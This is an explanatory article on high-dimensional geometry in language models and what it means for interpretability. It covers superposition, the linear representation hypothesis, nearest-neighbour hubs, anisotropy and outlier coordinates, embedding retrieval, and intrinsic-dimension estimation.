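# High-dimensional representations in language models: what they cost interpretability and what they give the model

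## Dimensions, features and the curse of dimensionality

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in small models and thousands in larger ones. Nearly everything the model does is arithmetic on these vectors. Each vector is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. Statisticians have long warned that high-dimensional spaces are hard to learn in, search and picture. Language models learn in them anyway, but researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what happens inside trained networks, still have to make sense of these spaces without being able to picture them.

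### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent model with a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, 48 layers, and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The length of these vectors is the model's width, written d. To process the last token of the fragment "She poured the tea into the", the model starts by looking up the token's *embedding* in a table that has one row of 4,096 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. At this point the vector for "the" is the same as in any other sentence, so it contains no information about the tea.

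Each layer then changes the vector in two steps. First, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, here perhaps from "poured" and "tea". The second step, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, uses only this token's vector. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function (one that replaces negative numbers with zero, for example), and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 4,096 numbers. Each intermediate number is a *neuron*. Both steps add their output to the vector, and the running total is the *residual stream*. Its value at a given layer is the token's *activation* there.

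After 48 layers and 96 additions, the model applies the *unembedding*, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. It takes the dot product of the final activation with each row (multiplying the two lists number by number, then adding up the results) and converts the 196,608 totals into probabilities. If the model has worked correctly, the row for "cup" gets a high total.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the residual stream as a communication channel, because the layers exchange information only through it. They point out that this channel is narrow compared with the number of neurons writing to it. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 MLPs have written to the stream, with a total of 100 neurons for every coordinate. Individual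 coordinates have no meaning of their own. Rotating the whole space, and adjusting every matrix that touches it to match, would change the coordinates but leave the model's outputs identical. The neurons can't be rotated in this way, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately.

"Width" is harder to define in newer models that carry several parallel residual streams for each token, such as those described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). In the smaller one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, d is 4,096 but there are four streams, so each layer passes 16,384 numbers per token to the next. Every attention or MLP step first combines the four streams into one vector of 4,096 numbers and computes on that. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a typical step in the trained model draws on about two of the four streams.

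### Width, intrinsic dimension and number of features

The *intrinsic dimension* of a set of points is the number of independent ways in which the set varies around any given point. A coiled wire has an intrinsic dimension of one, because the only way to move along it is forward or back, even though it takes three numbers to locate a point of the wire in the room. Similarly, activations sit in a space of d dimensions, but their intrinsic dimension may be far smaller.

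The number of features, n, is a separate count from the width and the intrinsic dimension. A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents, such as that the text is French, or that a quotation is still open. n can be far larger than the width. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, contrasts the thousands of dimensions in each layer with the millions of distinct concepts that a network seems to represent. A model can have a low intrinsic dimension and a huge number of features because n counts every feature that could be active in any text, while only a small number, s, are active in a particular one. Much confusion comes from remarks about "the dimension" of a model's representations that are true of one of these counts and false of the others.

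### The classical curse

The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" while working on dynamic programming, an optimisation method that needs a value for every possible state of a system. The phrase refers to how quickly volume grows as dimensions are added. About 100 evenly spaced points cover the interval from 0 to 1 at a spacing of 0.01, but covering a ten-dimensional unit cube at the same spacing takes about 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, points.

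Even a much coarser grid soon has too many cells to cover as coordinates are added. If each coordinate is recorded only as high or low, d coordinates have 2^d combinations, which is about 10¹²³³ for d = 4,096. DeepSeek-V4-Flash trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, which at one token per combination is enough for only about 45 of the 4,096 coordinates. Language models therefore do not learn by seeing an example near every point where they might have to give an answer.

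The other half of the curse is the *concentration of distances*. As dimensions increase, the gap between a point's smallest and largest distances to other points shrinks relative to the distances themselves, until all the other points are almost equally far away. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, illustrate this with 10,000 distances between random points whose coordinates each follow a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. In 3 dimensions some pairs are close together and others far apart, but in 300 dimensions most distances are near 25 and none is below 20.

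Two such points differ in each coordinate by an amount whose square averages 2, so over d coordinates the squared distance averages 2d and the distance is close to √(2d). For d = 300, that is 24.5. The scatter around this value stays at about 1 as d grows. In 3 dimensions, where the average distance is about 2.3, a scatter of 1 means that some neighbours are much nearer than others. In 300 dimensions it is 4 per cent of the distance, and in 4,096 dimensions about 1 per cent. Every point still has a nearest neighbour, but as Nielsen and colleagues note, a little added noise is likely to change which point that is.

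The calculation makes the strong assumption that coordinates vary independently. When coordinates vary together, distances keep more of their contrast, and a set of points with low intrinsic dimension can behave like points in a low-dimensional space even when each point has many coordinates. Gaussian points are a baseline, and whether activations behave like them has to be measured.

### The curse for the interpreter

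In June 2022, Chris Olah applied the curse of dimensionality to interpretability in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. People usually raise the curse as a puzzle about how anything can learn a function over a high-dimensional space without an exponential amount of data. Olah asked how anyone can hope to understand such a function without an exponential amount of time, since the space is too large to check the function's behaviour point by point.

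Researchers can avoid the curse of dimensionality by studying toy networks with few inputs, or by describing a network's behaviour only near one example. Olah's own answer drew on how programmers reverse engineer software. A program also accepts an astronomical number of inputs, but a programmer can understand it because its code is a description of finite length. A network's parameters, the trained numbers in its matrices, are a finite description too. But a reader can't understand a parameter without understanding the activations it connects, just as they can't understand y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. Those activations are vectors with thousands of coordinates, so the curse applies to them as well. Programmers deal with this by dividing the computer's memory into variables and working out each one separately. Olah concluded that interpretability researchers must likewise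 break activations into parts that they can understand independently.

If an activation records 1,000 yes-or-no properties, it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, but someone can interpret any of them by learning what each of the 1,000 properties means. This works only if the meaning of each property does not depend on the values of the others.

Olah argued that even the thin part of the space filled by real text and images is very large, giving up his earlier view that understanding this part would be enough. Starting from almost any photograph, one can let an arbitrary object enter from any side of the frame, and each such change is a further dimension. His argument is persuasive for whole inputs, but it relies on examples, not measurements.

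The analogy with software is the weaker part of Olah's argument, because programmers choose variables partly so that they can think about them, whereas nobody arranged a network's activations for a reader. Olah acknowledged that many neurons are *polysemantic*, responding to several unrelated properties at once. His argument shows what an interpreter needs in order to understand a network completely, but not whether networks have it. Not all researchers now look for understandable parts in the activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) still aims to understand small pieces in isolation and then combine the explanations, but it splits up the parameters instead, on the grounds that popular methods for splitting up activations in effect train a replacement model with a different architecture.

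### Features as directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the requirement a more exact form by separating two properties. *Decomposability* means that one can describe an activation in terms of features whose meaning does not depend on the values of other features. *Linearity* means that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. If feature i is present with strength xᵢ and has direction Wᵢ, the activation is the sum

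x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks represent features in this way. Features can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the text, but they must combine into the activation by simple addition. Elhage and colleagues expected this because a layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so a neuron can use a single dot product to pick out a feature that has its own direction. Picking out a feature stored in a more complicated way would take several layers.

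The best-known evidence for the linear representation hypothesis predates transformers. In some word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Such analogies are less reliable than their fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30 per cent in a larger one. Results also depend on which feature researchers look for. In a small transformer that had learned Othello from lists of moves, a linear readout of the board position was right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time when it labelled pieces "black" or "white", but 99 per cent of the time when it labelled them "mine" or "yours".

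Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version already has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models place on a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because showing that one feature is not a direction doesn't rule out that others are. Lee and colleagues propose stating any such claim for a particular model, layer, definition of the feature and set of test data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) takes a compatible view, treating the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. The hypothesis has failed as a universal law, but it has been useful to interpretability researchers as a working assumption tested one feature at a time.

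### Room for nearly perpendicular directions

If features are directions, it matters how many directions a space can hold while keeping them easy to tell apart. This is easy for two features when their directions are perpendicular, so that their cosine (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1) is zero. A space of d dimensions can hold at most d directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another.

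Two directions picked at random in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular. If we rotate the space so that the first direction lies along the first axis, the cosine of the angle between them is the first coordinate of the second vector. That vector has length 1, so the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The typical size of the cosine is therefore 1/√d. In three dimensions this is 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. At d = 4,096 it is 1/64, or 0.016, an angle of about 89 degrees.

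This is the same phenomenon as the concentration of distances. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine, so if nearly all cosines are close to 0, nearly all distances are close to √2. Cosines near 0 therefore make neighbours hard to rank, but they also keep interference between directions low.

The number of directions that fit depends on how much overlap, ε, is acceptable. According to Levine, for a fixed ε this number grows at least exponentially with d, with an exponent proportional to ε²d. Two random directions overlap by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−ε²d/2), so a set of about e^(ε²d/4) directions can avoid every such overlap. For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, this guarantees about 28,000 directions, seven times the width. Doubling the width squares that number, to about 780 million. Accepting an overlap of 0.2 at the original width raises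 the guaranteed number from 28,000 to 6 × 10¹⁷.

Room for many directions is useful only if a model can read the features back. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved that a width of the order of s² log n is enough to store n features, of which at most s are active at once, and to recover each one approximately with a single dot product. For a fixed s, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the width, so a model can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called *superposition*. They also proved that recovering features this way is impossible with a much smaller width, whereas an elaborate nonlinear decoder would need only a width of the order of s log(n/s). Their proof shows that the direction used to read one feature must be nearly perpendicular to the directions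 that store the others, but that, contrary to a common picture, the stored directions need not be nearly perpendicular to each other.

Not all trained models keep their token embeddings nearly orthogonal. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, computed the cosines between all pairs of token embeddings in dozens of open models and used the average plus two standard deviations as a measure of how much overlap each model allows. In one group, mostly of wider models, the result was below 0.1. This is low, although random directions at d = 4,096 would give 0.03. In a second group it was above 0.2, and the average cosine alone was typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all the models in the second group use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, which may be part of the reason. Embeddings are also only a proxy for features, whose directions nobody can list in advance.

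Lee and colleagues point out that in a space this large, even random concepts have nearly perpendicular directions. Researchers therefore can't conclude from perpendicular directions alone that a model keeps two concepts apart. This observation has weakened some earlier claims about how models organise meaning.

A language model makes predictions by taking dot products with directions that training has already fixed, so it never has to search the space. Someone interpreting the model has its activations but no list of those directions. This suggests that high dimensionality helps the model and hinders the interpreter, but it may also hinder the model, for instance when overlapping features interfere with each other's readouts. Experiments are needed to determine which of them it hinders, and the answer may differ between tasks.

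## Nearest neighbours and cosine similarity in language models

A language model predicts the next token by comparing its final activation with every row of the unembedding. Researchers also compare vectors, for instance to find out which words or passages a model represents as similar. Both kinds of comparison could be affected by the concentration of distances, which leaves all points almost equally far apart. Nielsen and colleagues tested both kinds in the same five models and found that concentration affected most of the comparisons researchers make, but not the one the models use to predict tokens.

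### Counting hubs

When distances concentrate, nearly all points lie at about the same distance from the mean of the data. A point slightly closer to the mean is then slightly closer to almost every other point. Because the competing distances are nearly equal, this small difference can make it a *hub*, a nearest neighbour of many points unrelated to it.

The *k-occurrence* of a point x, written N_k(x), is the number of points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Within a set, each point has a list of k nearest neighbours, so the average k-occurrence is exactly k. In low dimensions, most points have a k-occurrence close to k. In high dimensions, a few points, called hubs, make up a large share of the entries in these lists, and most points appear in very few lists.

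Nielsen and colleagues measure this imbalance by the skewness of the k-occurrences, which is the average of ((N_k − μ)/σ)³, where μ is their mean and σ their standard deviation. A symmetric distribution has a skewness of 0. Cubing gives extreme values great weight. If one point in 100 filled all the nearest-neighbour places, shared equally, the skewness would be about 10, and if one point in 1,000 did, it would be about 32. Nielsen and colleagues count a skewness of 3 as high.

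### Hubs among a model's predictions

Next-token prediction is a nearest-neighbour search if the distance from a context x to a token y is 1 − p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the model's probability that y comes next. The ten nearest neighbours of a context are then the ten most likely next tokens. Nielsen and colleagues proved that these distances do not concentrate as the model's width grows, unless its predictions approach a uniform distribution in every context.

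The proof uses an earlier theorem that distances can concentrate only if their variance divided by their squared mean goes to zero. With a vocabulary of v tokens, the probabilities in each context add up to 1, so the mean distance is 1 − 1/v at any width. The variance is the average of (p(y|x) − 1/v)² over all tokens and contexts. It vanishes only if every token has probability 1/v in every context, and training pushes a model away from that uniform distribution.

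This guarantee is weaker than it looks. If a model with a vocabulary of v = 50,000 tokens is certain of the next token, the variance of the distances is about 1/v. Their standard deviation is then about 0.4 per cent of their mean, compared with 1 per cent for Gaussian points at d = 4,096. Almost every token lies at a distance close to 1, but the ranking is still informative because a few likely tokens are much nearer than the rest. The distances that Nielsen and colleagues measured are better evidence for this, since they did not concentrate in any of the five models.

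The models were OPT-6.7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each received 50,000 contexts of 20 words from each of three corpora: Bookcorpus (novels), WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) and Pile10k (a mixed sample). Nielsen and colleagues set k to 10 and called a token a hub if its k-occurrence was at least 100.

Although the distances did not concentrate, every model had about 500 hubs on every corpus, and the skewness ranged from 41 to 90. In each case, at least one token was among the ten most likely in more than 10,000 of the 50,000 contexts. Some of the skewness may reflect vocabulary size, because a larger vocabulary contains more tokens that are almost never plausible. Mistral, with 32,000 tokens, had the lowest skewness, and Llama, with 128,000, had the highest.

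The largest hubs were the line break, the comma, "the", "and" and "in". Across all models and corpora, the rank correlation between a hub's k-occurrence and its frequency in the corpus was at least 0.63. The hubs changed with the type of text. For Pythia on Pile10k, the correlation was 0.71 with frequencies from Pile10k but only 0.25 with frequencies from the novels. Pythia had hubs early in training, but they matched token frequency poorly at first and better as training went on.

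When Pythia's top prediction on Pile10k was a hub, it was right 39 per cent of the time, against 28 per cent otherwise. Its overall accuracy was 37 per cent, which implies that roughly four in five of its top predictions were among its 540 hubs. Hub predictions were more accurate for all five models on all three corpora, by 5 to 11 percentage points. Common words are easier to guess, so this does not prove that being a hub makes a prediction better, but it does show that these hubs are not the meaningless neighbours that concentration produces.

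### Hubs in researchers' comparisons

Nielsen and colleagues then compared contexts using the Euclidean distance between the last layer's activations for their final tokens. These distances did concentrate, though less tightly than for Gaussian points. For Pythia on the novels, no two contexts were closer than 15, and only two distances were below 20. Skewness was 9 to 12 for Pythia and 3 to 6 for Olmo and Llama. The hubs were neighbours of passages with unrelated meanings. One of Pythia's largest hubs was a fragment of citations from a text about bin packing.

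Distances between the rows of the unembedding concentrated in Pythia and Opt, but in Olmo, Mistral and Llama they ranged down to zero. Nielsen and colleagues could not explain the difference. The wider range of distances did not eliminate the hubs. These had no correlation with token frequency and were mostly junk, such as long runs of spaces or the placeholder "madeupword0000". One token in Opt was among the ten nearest neighbours of 49,567 others, nearly the whole vocabulary.

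Training barely changes the rows of tokens that almost never occur, so these rows might have stayed near the centre. Olmo fits this explanation, since rescaling all its rows to length 1 reduced the skewness from 48 to 2.9 and left only two hubs. In Opt, however, the same rescaling raised the skewness from 134 to 188.

Nielsen and colleagues also compared pairs of unembedding rows using the model's own measure, the dot product followed by softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities). The probabilities were nearly uniform, which is the one case in which their theorem offers no guarantee, and junk hubs appeared again. They advise researchers to correct for hubs with one of the many existing methods before interpreting a list of neighbours.

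### Why two random tokens look alike

Many researchers prefer cosine similarity to Euclidean distance because it ignores the length of vectors. Random directions in 768 dimensions have cosines within a few hundredths of 0. In 2019 Kawin Ethayarajh reported much higher cosines between the token vectors of several language models. In the last layer of GPT-2, any two words had a cosine close to 1. The vectors all seemed to lie in a narrow cone, leaving most of the space unused. The average cosine between randomly chosen token vectors became a standard measure of *anisotropy*, the uneven use of directions.

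Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced most of this similarity to a few coordinates. The cosine of two vectors u and v is the sum of uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖‖v‖) over all coordinates i, so they could calculate how much each coordinate contributed. They used 500,000 random pairs of tokens in four transformers with d = 768. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average cosine was 0.885, and three coordinates supplied 97 per cent of it. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied at least 99 per cent. Two older sets of word vectors, Word2Vec and GloVe, had average cosines of only 0.13 and 0.10, and no coordinate stood out.

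Four coordinates are enough to show the effect. Take

u = (10, 1, 2, −1) and v = (10, −1, −2, 1).

These vectors are exact opposites except in the first coordinate. Their dot product is 100 − 1 − 4 − 1 = 94 and each has a squared length of 106, so their cosine is 94/106, or about 0.89. Without the first coordinate, the cosine would be −1.

The vector w = (2, 1, 2, −1) matches u in every coordinate except the first. Its cosine with u is 26/(√106 × √10), or 0.80, so by cosine similarity u is closer to its near-opposite v than to w. A large coordinate that hardly varies makes all vectors seem similar by this measure. If it varies a lot, it also determines which vectors seem most similar.

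In a real model, the large coordinate can outweigh hundreds of others because the products of unrelated coordinates are as often negative as positive and nearly cancel. If the shared coordinate has size c and the others have typical size σ, the cosine in d dimensions is about c²/(c² + dσ²). It reaches 0.5 when c is √d times σ, which is 28 times at d = 768 and 64 times at d = 4,096. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averaged 180 while the others had a standard deviation of 0.77. That ratio of more than 230 gives a cosine of about 0.99 for tokens with nothing else in common.

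Timkey and van Schijndel also tested whether similarities computed without the largest coordinates could predict the original ones. In the first layers, they predicted them almost perfectly. In XLNet's last layer, similarities computed without one coordinate explained only 3 per cent of the variance in the originals. In GPT-2's last layer, the figure was 23 per cent after removing three coordinates. Yet setting these coordinates to zero in the last layer barely changed either model's predictions, so researchers who relied on cosine similarity there had in effect been studying a few coordinates that the models hardly used.

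As a simple remedy, Timkey and van Schijndel subtracted each coordinate's mean and divided by its standard deviation. Cosines then agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in almost every layer. The last layers, which had seemed poor at representing meaning in earlier work, did about as well as the middle ones.

Anisotropy can also arise without large coordinates. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space*, found average cosines of 0.24 to 0.27 in six languages, although no coordinate contributed more than about 4 per cent of the total. In the English version of BERT, one coordinate contributed 38 per cent. Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, however, found outlier coordinates in multilingual BERT. They noted that they had used a different version of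 the model, which distinguishes capital letters, and had averaged token vectors over whole sentences, which makes the test for outliers more sensitive.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Hämmerl and colleagues found their dominant coordinates in the eighth layer, where one accounted for 0.39 of an average cosine of 0.73. In the last layer, the only one that Rajaee and Pilehvar examined in detail, the largest outlier accounted for 0.03 of 0.61. So both studies found strong anisotropy in the last layer without a dominant coordinate. Standardising each coordinate separately can't fully correct this kind of anisotropy, because the vectors may vary most along directions that mix many coordinates.

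"Anisotropy" also has a second meaning. In *Compression Hacking*, Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025) define it as the variance of the vectors along their most variable direction divided by the variance along their least variable one. They subtract the mean first, so a large coordinate that is the same for every token doesn't affect their measure, though it would push the average cosine towards 1. By their measure, models with more compressed representations are also more anisotropic, because having many directions with almost no variance makes a model look highly compressed.

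### What the large coordinates do

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) studied the unusually large coordinates, or outliers, in BERT and the related model RoBERTa. They found that the size of a token's activation in these coordinates correlates with how common the token was in the training data, far more than in other coordinates. They found no similar outliers in a model of protein sequences or a model of speech. Both models have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens, so this result is consistent with an explanation based on word frequency. But an image model did have outliers, so skewed word counts can't fully explain them.

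Puccetti and colleagues disabled two of these coordinates in every layer of BERT by setting 48 of the model's 110 million parameters to zero. Accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 84.5 to 58.4 per cent. Disabling two random coordinates had no effect. Timkey and van Schijndel found that predictions barely changed, but they intervened in one layer at a time, and the mismatch between similarity and behaviour was weaker in BERT than in GPT-2 and XLNet. In earlier work by Olga Kovaleva and colleagues, BERT recovered during the final training on a task if they removed the coordinates beforehand.

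Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied eight newer models with widths of 3,584 to 5,120. They looked for last-layer coordinates whose values were among the most extreme 1 per cent for at least half of 50,000 inputs, then set those coordinates to zero.

| Model | Outlier coordinates | Accuracy, full model (%) | Accuracy without outliers (%) | Distinct tokens predicted, full model | Distinct tokens predicted without outliers |
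|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 8,029 | 1,821 |
| Llama-8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 7,911 | 9,026 |

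In the five models that behaved alike (Qwen, Pythia, Mistral, OLMo2 and Llama), zeroing the outlier coordinates lowered accuracy and made the predictions more varied. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed any model's accuracy by more than 0.1 points. Keeping only the outliers reduced Pythia's predictions to 195 distinct tokens. It predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 contexts and was still right 4.7 per cent of the time.

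The model scores each token by taking the dot product of the final activation and that token's row in the unembedding. The rows of common tokens tend to have large values in the same coordinates where the final activation is large, so those tokens start with a high score. Pythia's 36 outlier coordinates add about as much to the scores of the common tokens they boost as the other 5,084 coordinates together. When a rarer word fits the context, the other coordinates can outweigh the outliers.

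This suggests a partial answer to how prediction hubs arise, a question Nielsen and colleagues left open. A model seems to keep common tokens near the top of its ranking partly through a few large coordinates, so the coordinates that distort a researcher's cosine similarities are useful to the model. Some models are exceptions. In OPT and Gemma, the outliers' contributions to the scores roughly cancel out, and Stable-12B lost accuracy without its outliers but predicted fewer distinct tokens rather than more. Puccetti and colleagues found that BERT also differs, predicting common tokens more often without its outliers. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the different type of model and the different criteria for outliers may explain this.

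*Massive activations* are another kind of extreme value. They appear mainly in the middle layers, in a few fixed coordinates and for only a few tokens. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) locates them on the first token and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through the Llama and Qwen models. One or two early attention or MLP steps write the huge values into the residual stream, where they stay because later steps only add to the stream. Steps near the end cancel them by adding values of the same size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 steps, step 4 writes the values and step 62 cancels them.

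The MLPs in these models multiply two linear functions of the same input. For the tokens in question, the output in an affected coordinate is roughly λ(s·h)², where h is the rescaled input, s is a direction and λ is a large constant. Only tokens whose h aligns with s get enormous values. The affected coordinates all have nearly the same s, so they become large together. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations emerge abruptly, within one layer.

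Before each step, the model rescales the activation to a fixed length. If massive activations in two or three coordinates account for nearly all of the length, rescaling shrinks the other coordinates to almost nothing, and the token enters every later step as nearly the same vector whatever the text. According to Sun and colleagues, such tokens in effect serve as extra parameters. Models use them as *attention sinks*, tokens that absorb a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. But Sun and colleagues could suppress either massive activations or attention sinks without making the model worse at predicting text. So massive activations have a function in the trained models, but a model trained differently can work without them.

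Models differ widely in how large their activations get. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports a maximum of around 8,000 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and only 30 to 40 for Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model. The choice of tokens may affect these figures, since Sun and colleagues found massive activations in Llama-3-8B. In models with large activations in the middle layers, one or two directions account for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in those layers, whereas in the other models it takes hundreds. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the token embeddings of six recent large models and found that those of GPT-OSS-120B were about 60 times as anisotropic as those of the next most anisotropic model.

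The training algorithm may partly explain why token embeddings share a common direction. At each step, the gradient for a token's score is p − y, where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all others. Both p and y add up to 1 over the vocabulary, so the gradients add up to zero, and plain gradient descent raises some scores by as much as it lowers others. Most language models are trained with the Adam optimiser, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. The adjusted gradients no longer cancel, so the embeddings can all drift in a common direction.

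*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk, 2025) argued that this division is a cause of anisotropic embeddings. A modified optimiser reduced the anisotropy and, with enough training data, also improved the models. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) analyses a simplified optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient, in a model that learns only overall token frequencies. The optimiser keeps lowering the score of every token that appears in fewer than half of the training batches, however improbable the token already is. Plain gradient descent does not have this bias. The bias explains a shift shared by many embeddings, but not why a few coordinates of the activations become so large.

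### Searching text embeddings

Search engines built on language models turn each passage into a text embedding, a single vector, and return the passages whose vectors are nearest to the query's vector. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model then uses those passages to answer the query. Both methods work only because nearest neighbours can be meaningful in high dimensions.

The most pessimistic recent results come from simulation. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, drew 500 random points from each of seven distributions, in 2 to 10,000 dimensions. After standardisation, the distributions behaved almost identically from about 100 dimensions upwards. The gap in cosine between the best match and its rivals shrank roughly as 1/√d, so ever smaller disturbances could change the top result, and hubs became more pronounced.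 Real text embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, well above that threshold. But the simulation used no text or embedding model, and its coordinates were independent of each other, an assumption that makes concentration as severe as possible.

Real embeddings have structure that random points lack. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) notes that documents on different topics form separate clusters. The overall mean may then lie outside all of them, which weakens the hubs that arise from being near the centre. Vector search works well in practice, and *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) proves conditions under which it remains stable. For example, a search restricted to documents with a certain attribute can be stable even when the unrestricted search is not, if the penalty for lacking the attribute is large enough.

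Hubs occur in real embeddings. *HypRAG* (2026) measured them with 6,980 queries on 100,000 passages from MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark. When the passage vector came from a single marker token, 97.45 per cent of the passages never appeared in any top ten. The top tens had only 69,800 places in total, so a random choice would have left out about half of the passages. A different way of combining the token vectors reduced the skewness to a quarter of what ordinary averaging gave. The severity of hubs thus depends heavily on how a system builds its embeddings, not only on how many dimensions they have. Image embeddings have the same problem in a milder form. In the least affected case that *GICDM* (2026) examined, with 1,024 dimensions, 10 per cent of the images were never among the five nearest neighbours of any other image.

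Ashrafi and Roth (2026), in *The Crowded Embedding Space*, kept the dimension fixed and varied the number of competing documents. In one test, they embedded 100 pairs of questions with the same meaning in 384 dimensions and used the first question in each pair to search for the second. The right question was nearly always the nearest neighbour until they added about 25,000 others. With about 200,000, it was nearest less than 60 per cent of the time. In another test, they checked whether the nearest neighbour of a film noir plot was also a film noir. After they added about 2,000 plots from action, thriller and crime films, the nearest neighbour was a film noir less than 20 per cent of the time.

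The decline was measured on real embeddings, but not all of it is a failure of geometry. A crime plot may really be the closest match to a film noir in everything except style. In a third test, on newsgroup posts, Ashrafi and Roth used the embeddings themselves to define the correct answer as the nearest document on the chosen topic, so the search was bound to start out perfect. They also claim that a system that learns from its users will gradually erase minority topics, but this claim relies on simulated feedback.

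In Ashrafi and Roth's simulations, adding dimensions delayed the collapse, so this kind of crowding is not a curse of dimensionality. It is also separate from the limits that an embedding's number of dimensions sets on what a search can return.

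## Intrinsic dimension across a model's layers

The coordinates of activations vary together, unlike those of random points, so the intrinsic dimension of activations can be far below the width. Researchers have estimated it layer by layer for dozens of language models and mostly found values in the tens, in spaces with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. The estimates often rise towards the middle layers and then fall. Researchers disagree about what this rise means and whether the estimates measure intrinsic dimension.

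### From distances to a dimension

If points cover a flat sheet evenly, doubling a circle's radius multiplies the number of points inside it by about four. In m dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the count by 2^m. An estimator can use this relationship to infer m, the intrinsic dimension, from the distances between neighbouring points.

The best-known estimator, TwoNN, comes from Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. It uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second-nearest, r₂. Imagine a ball around a point that just reaches the second neighbour. If the points have an even density at this scale, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball. The chance that it lies in a smaller ball, of radius r₂/μ, is the smaller ball's share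 of the volume, which is μ^(−m). So

P(r₂/r₁ > μ) = μ^(−m).

The formula doesn't depend on how densely the points are packed. It also implies that log(r₂/r₁) averages 1/m, so a simple estimate of m from N points is N divided by the sum of log(r₂/r₁) over all points.

Suppose five points have ratios of 1.05, 1.20, 1.41, 1.83 and 3.16. Their natural logarithms add up to 2.33, so the estimate is 5/2.33, or about 2.1, and the points probably lie on a surface. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) gives a shortcut, m = log 2 / log(median), that needs only the median ratio. For these points, it gives log 2 / log 1.41, or 2.0. The median ratio is 2 on a line, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.00017 in 4,096, so in high dimensions the estimate depends on tiny differences between distances.

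Facco and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms instead of averaging them. They estimated a dimension of 14.09 from 2,500 points in a 14-dimensional cube whose opposite faces they had joined to remove the edges. For a sheet rolled up in three dimensions, they estimated 2.01, so the method can recover the dimension of a curved surface when neighbours are close together.

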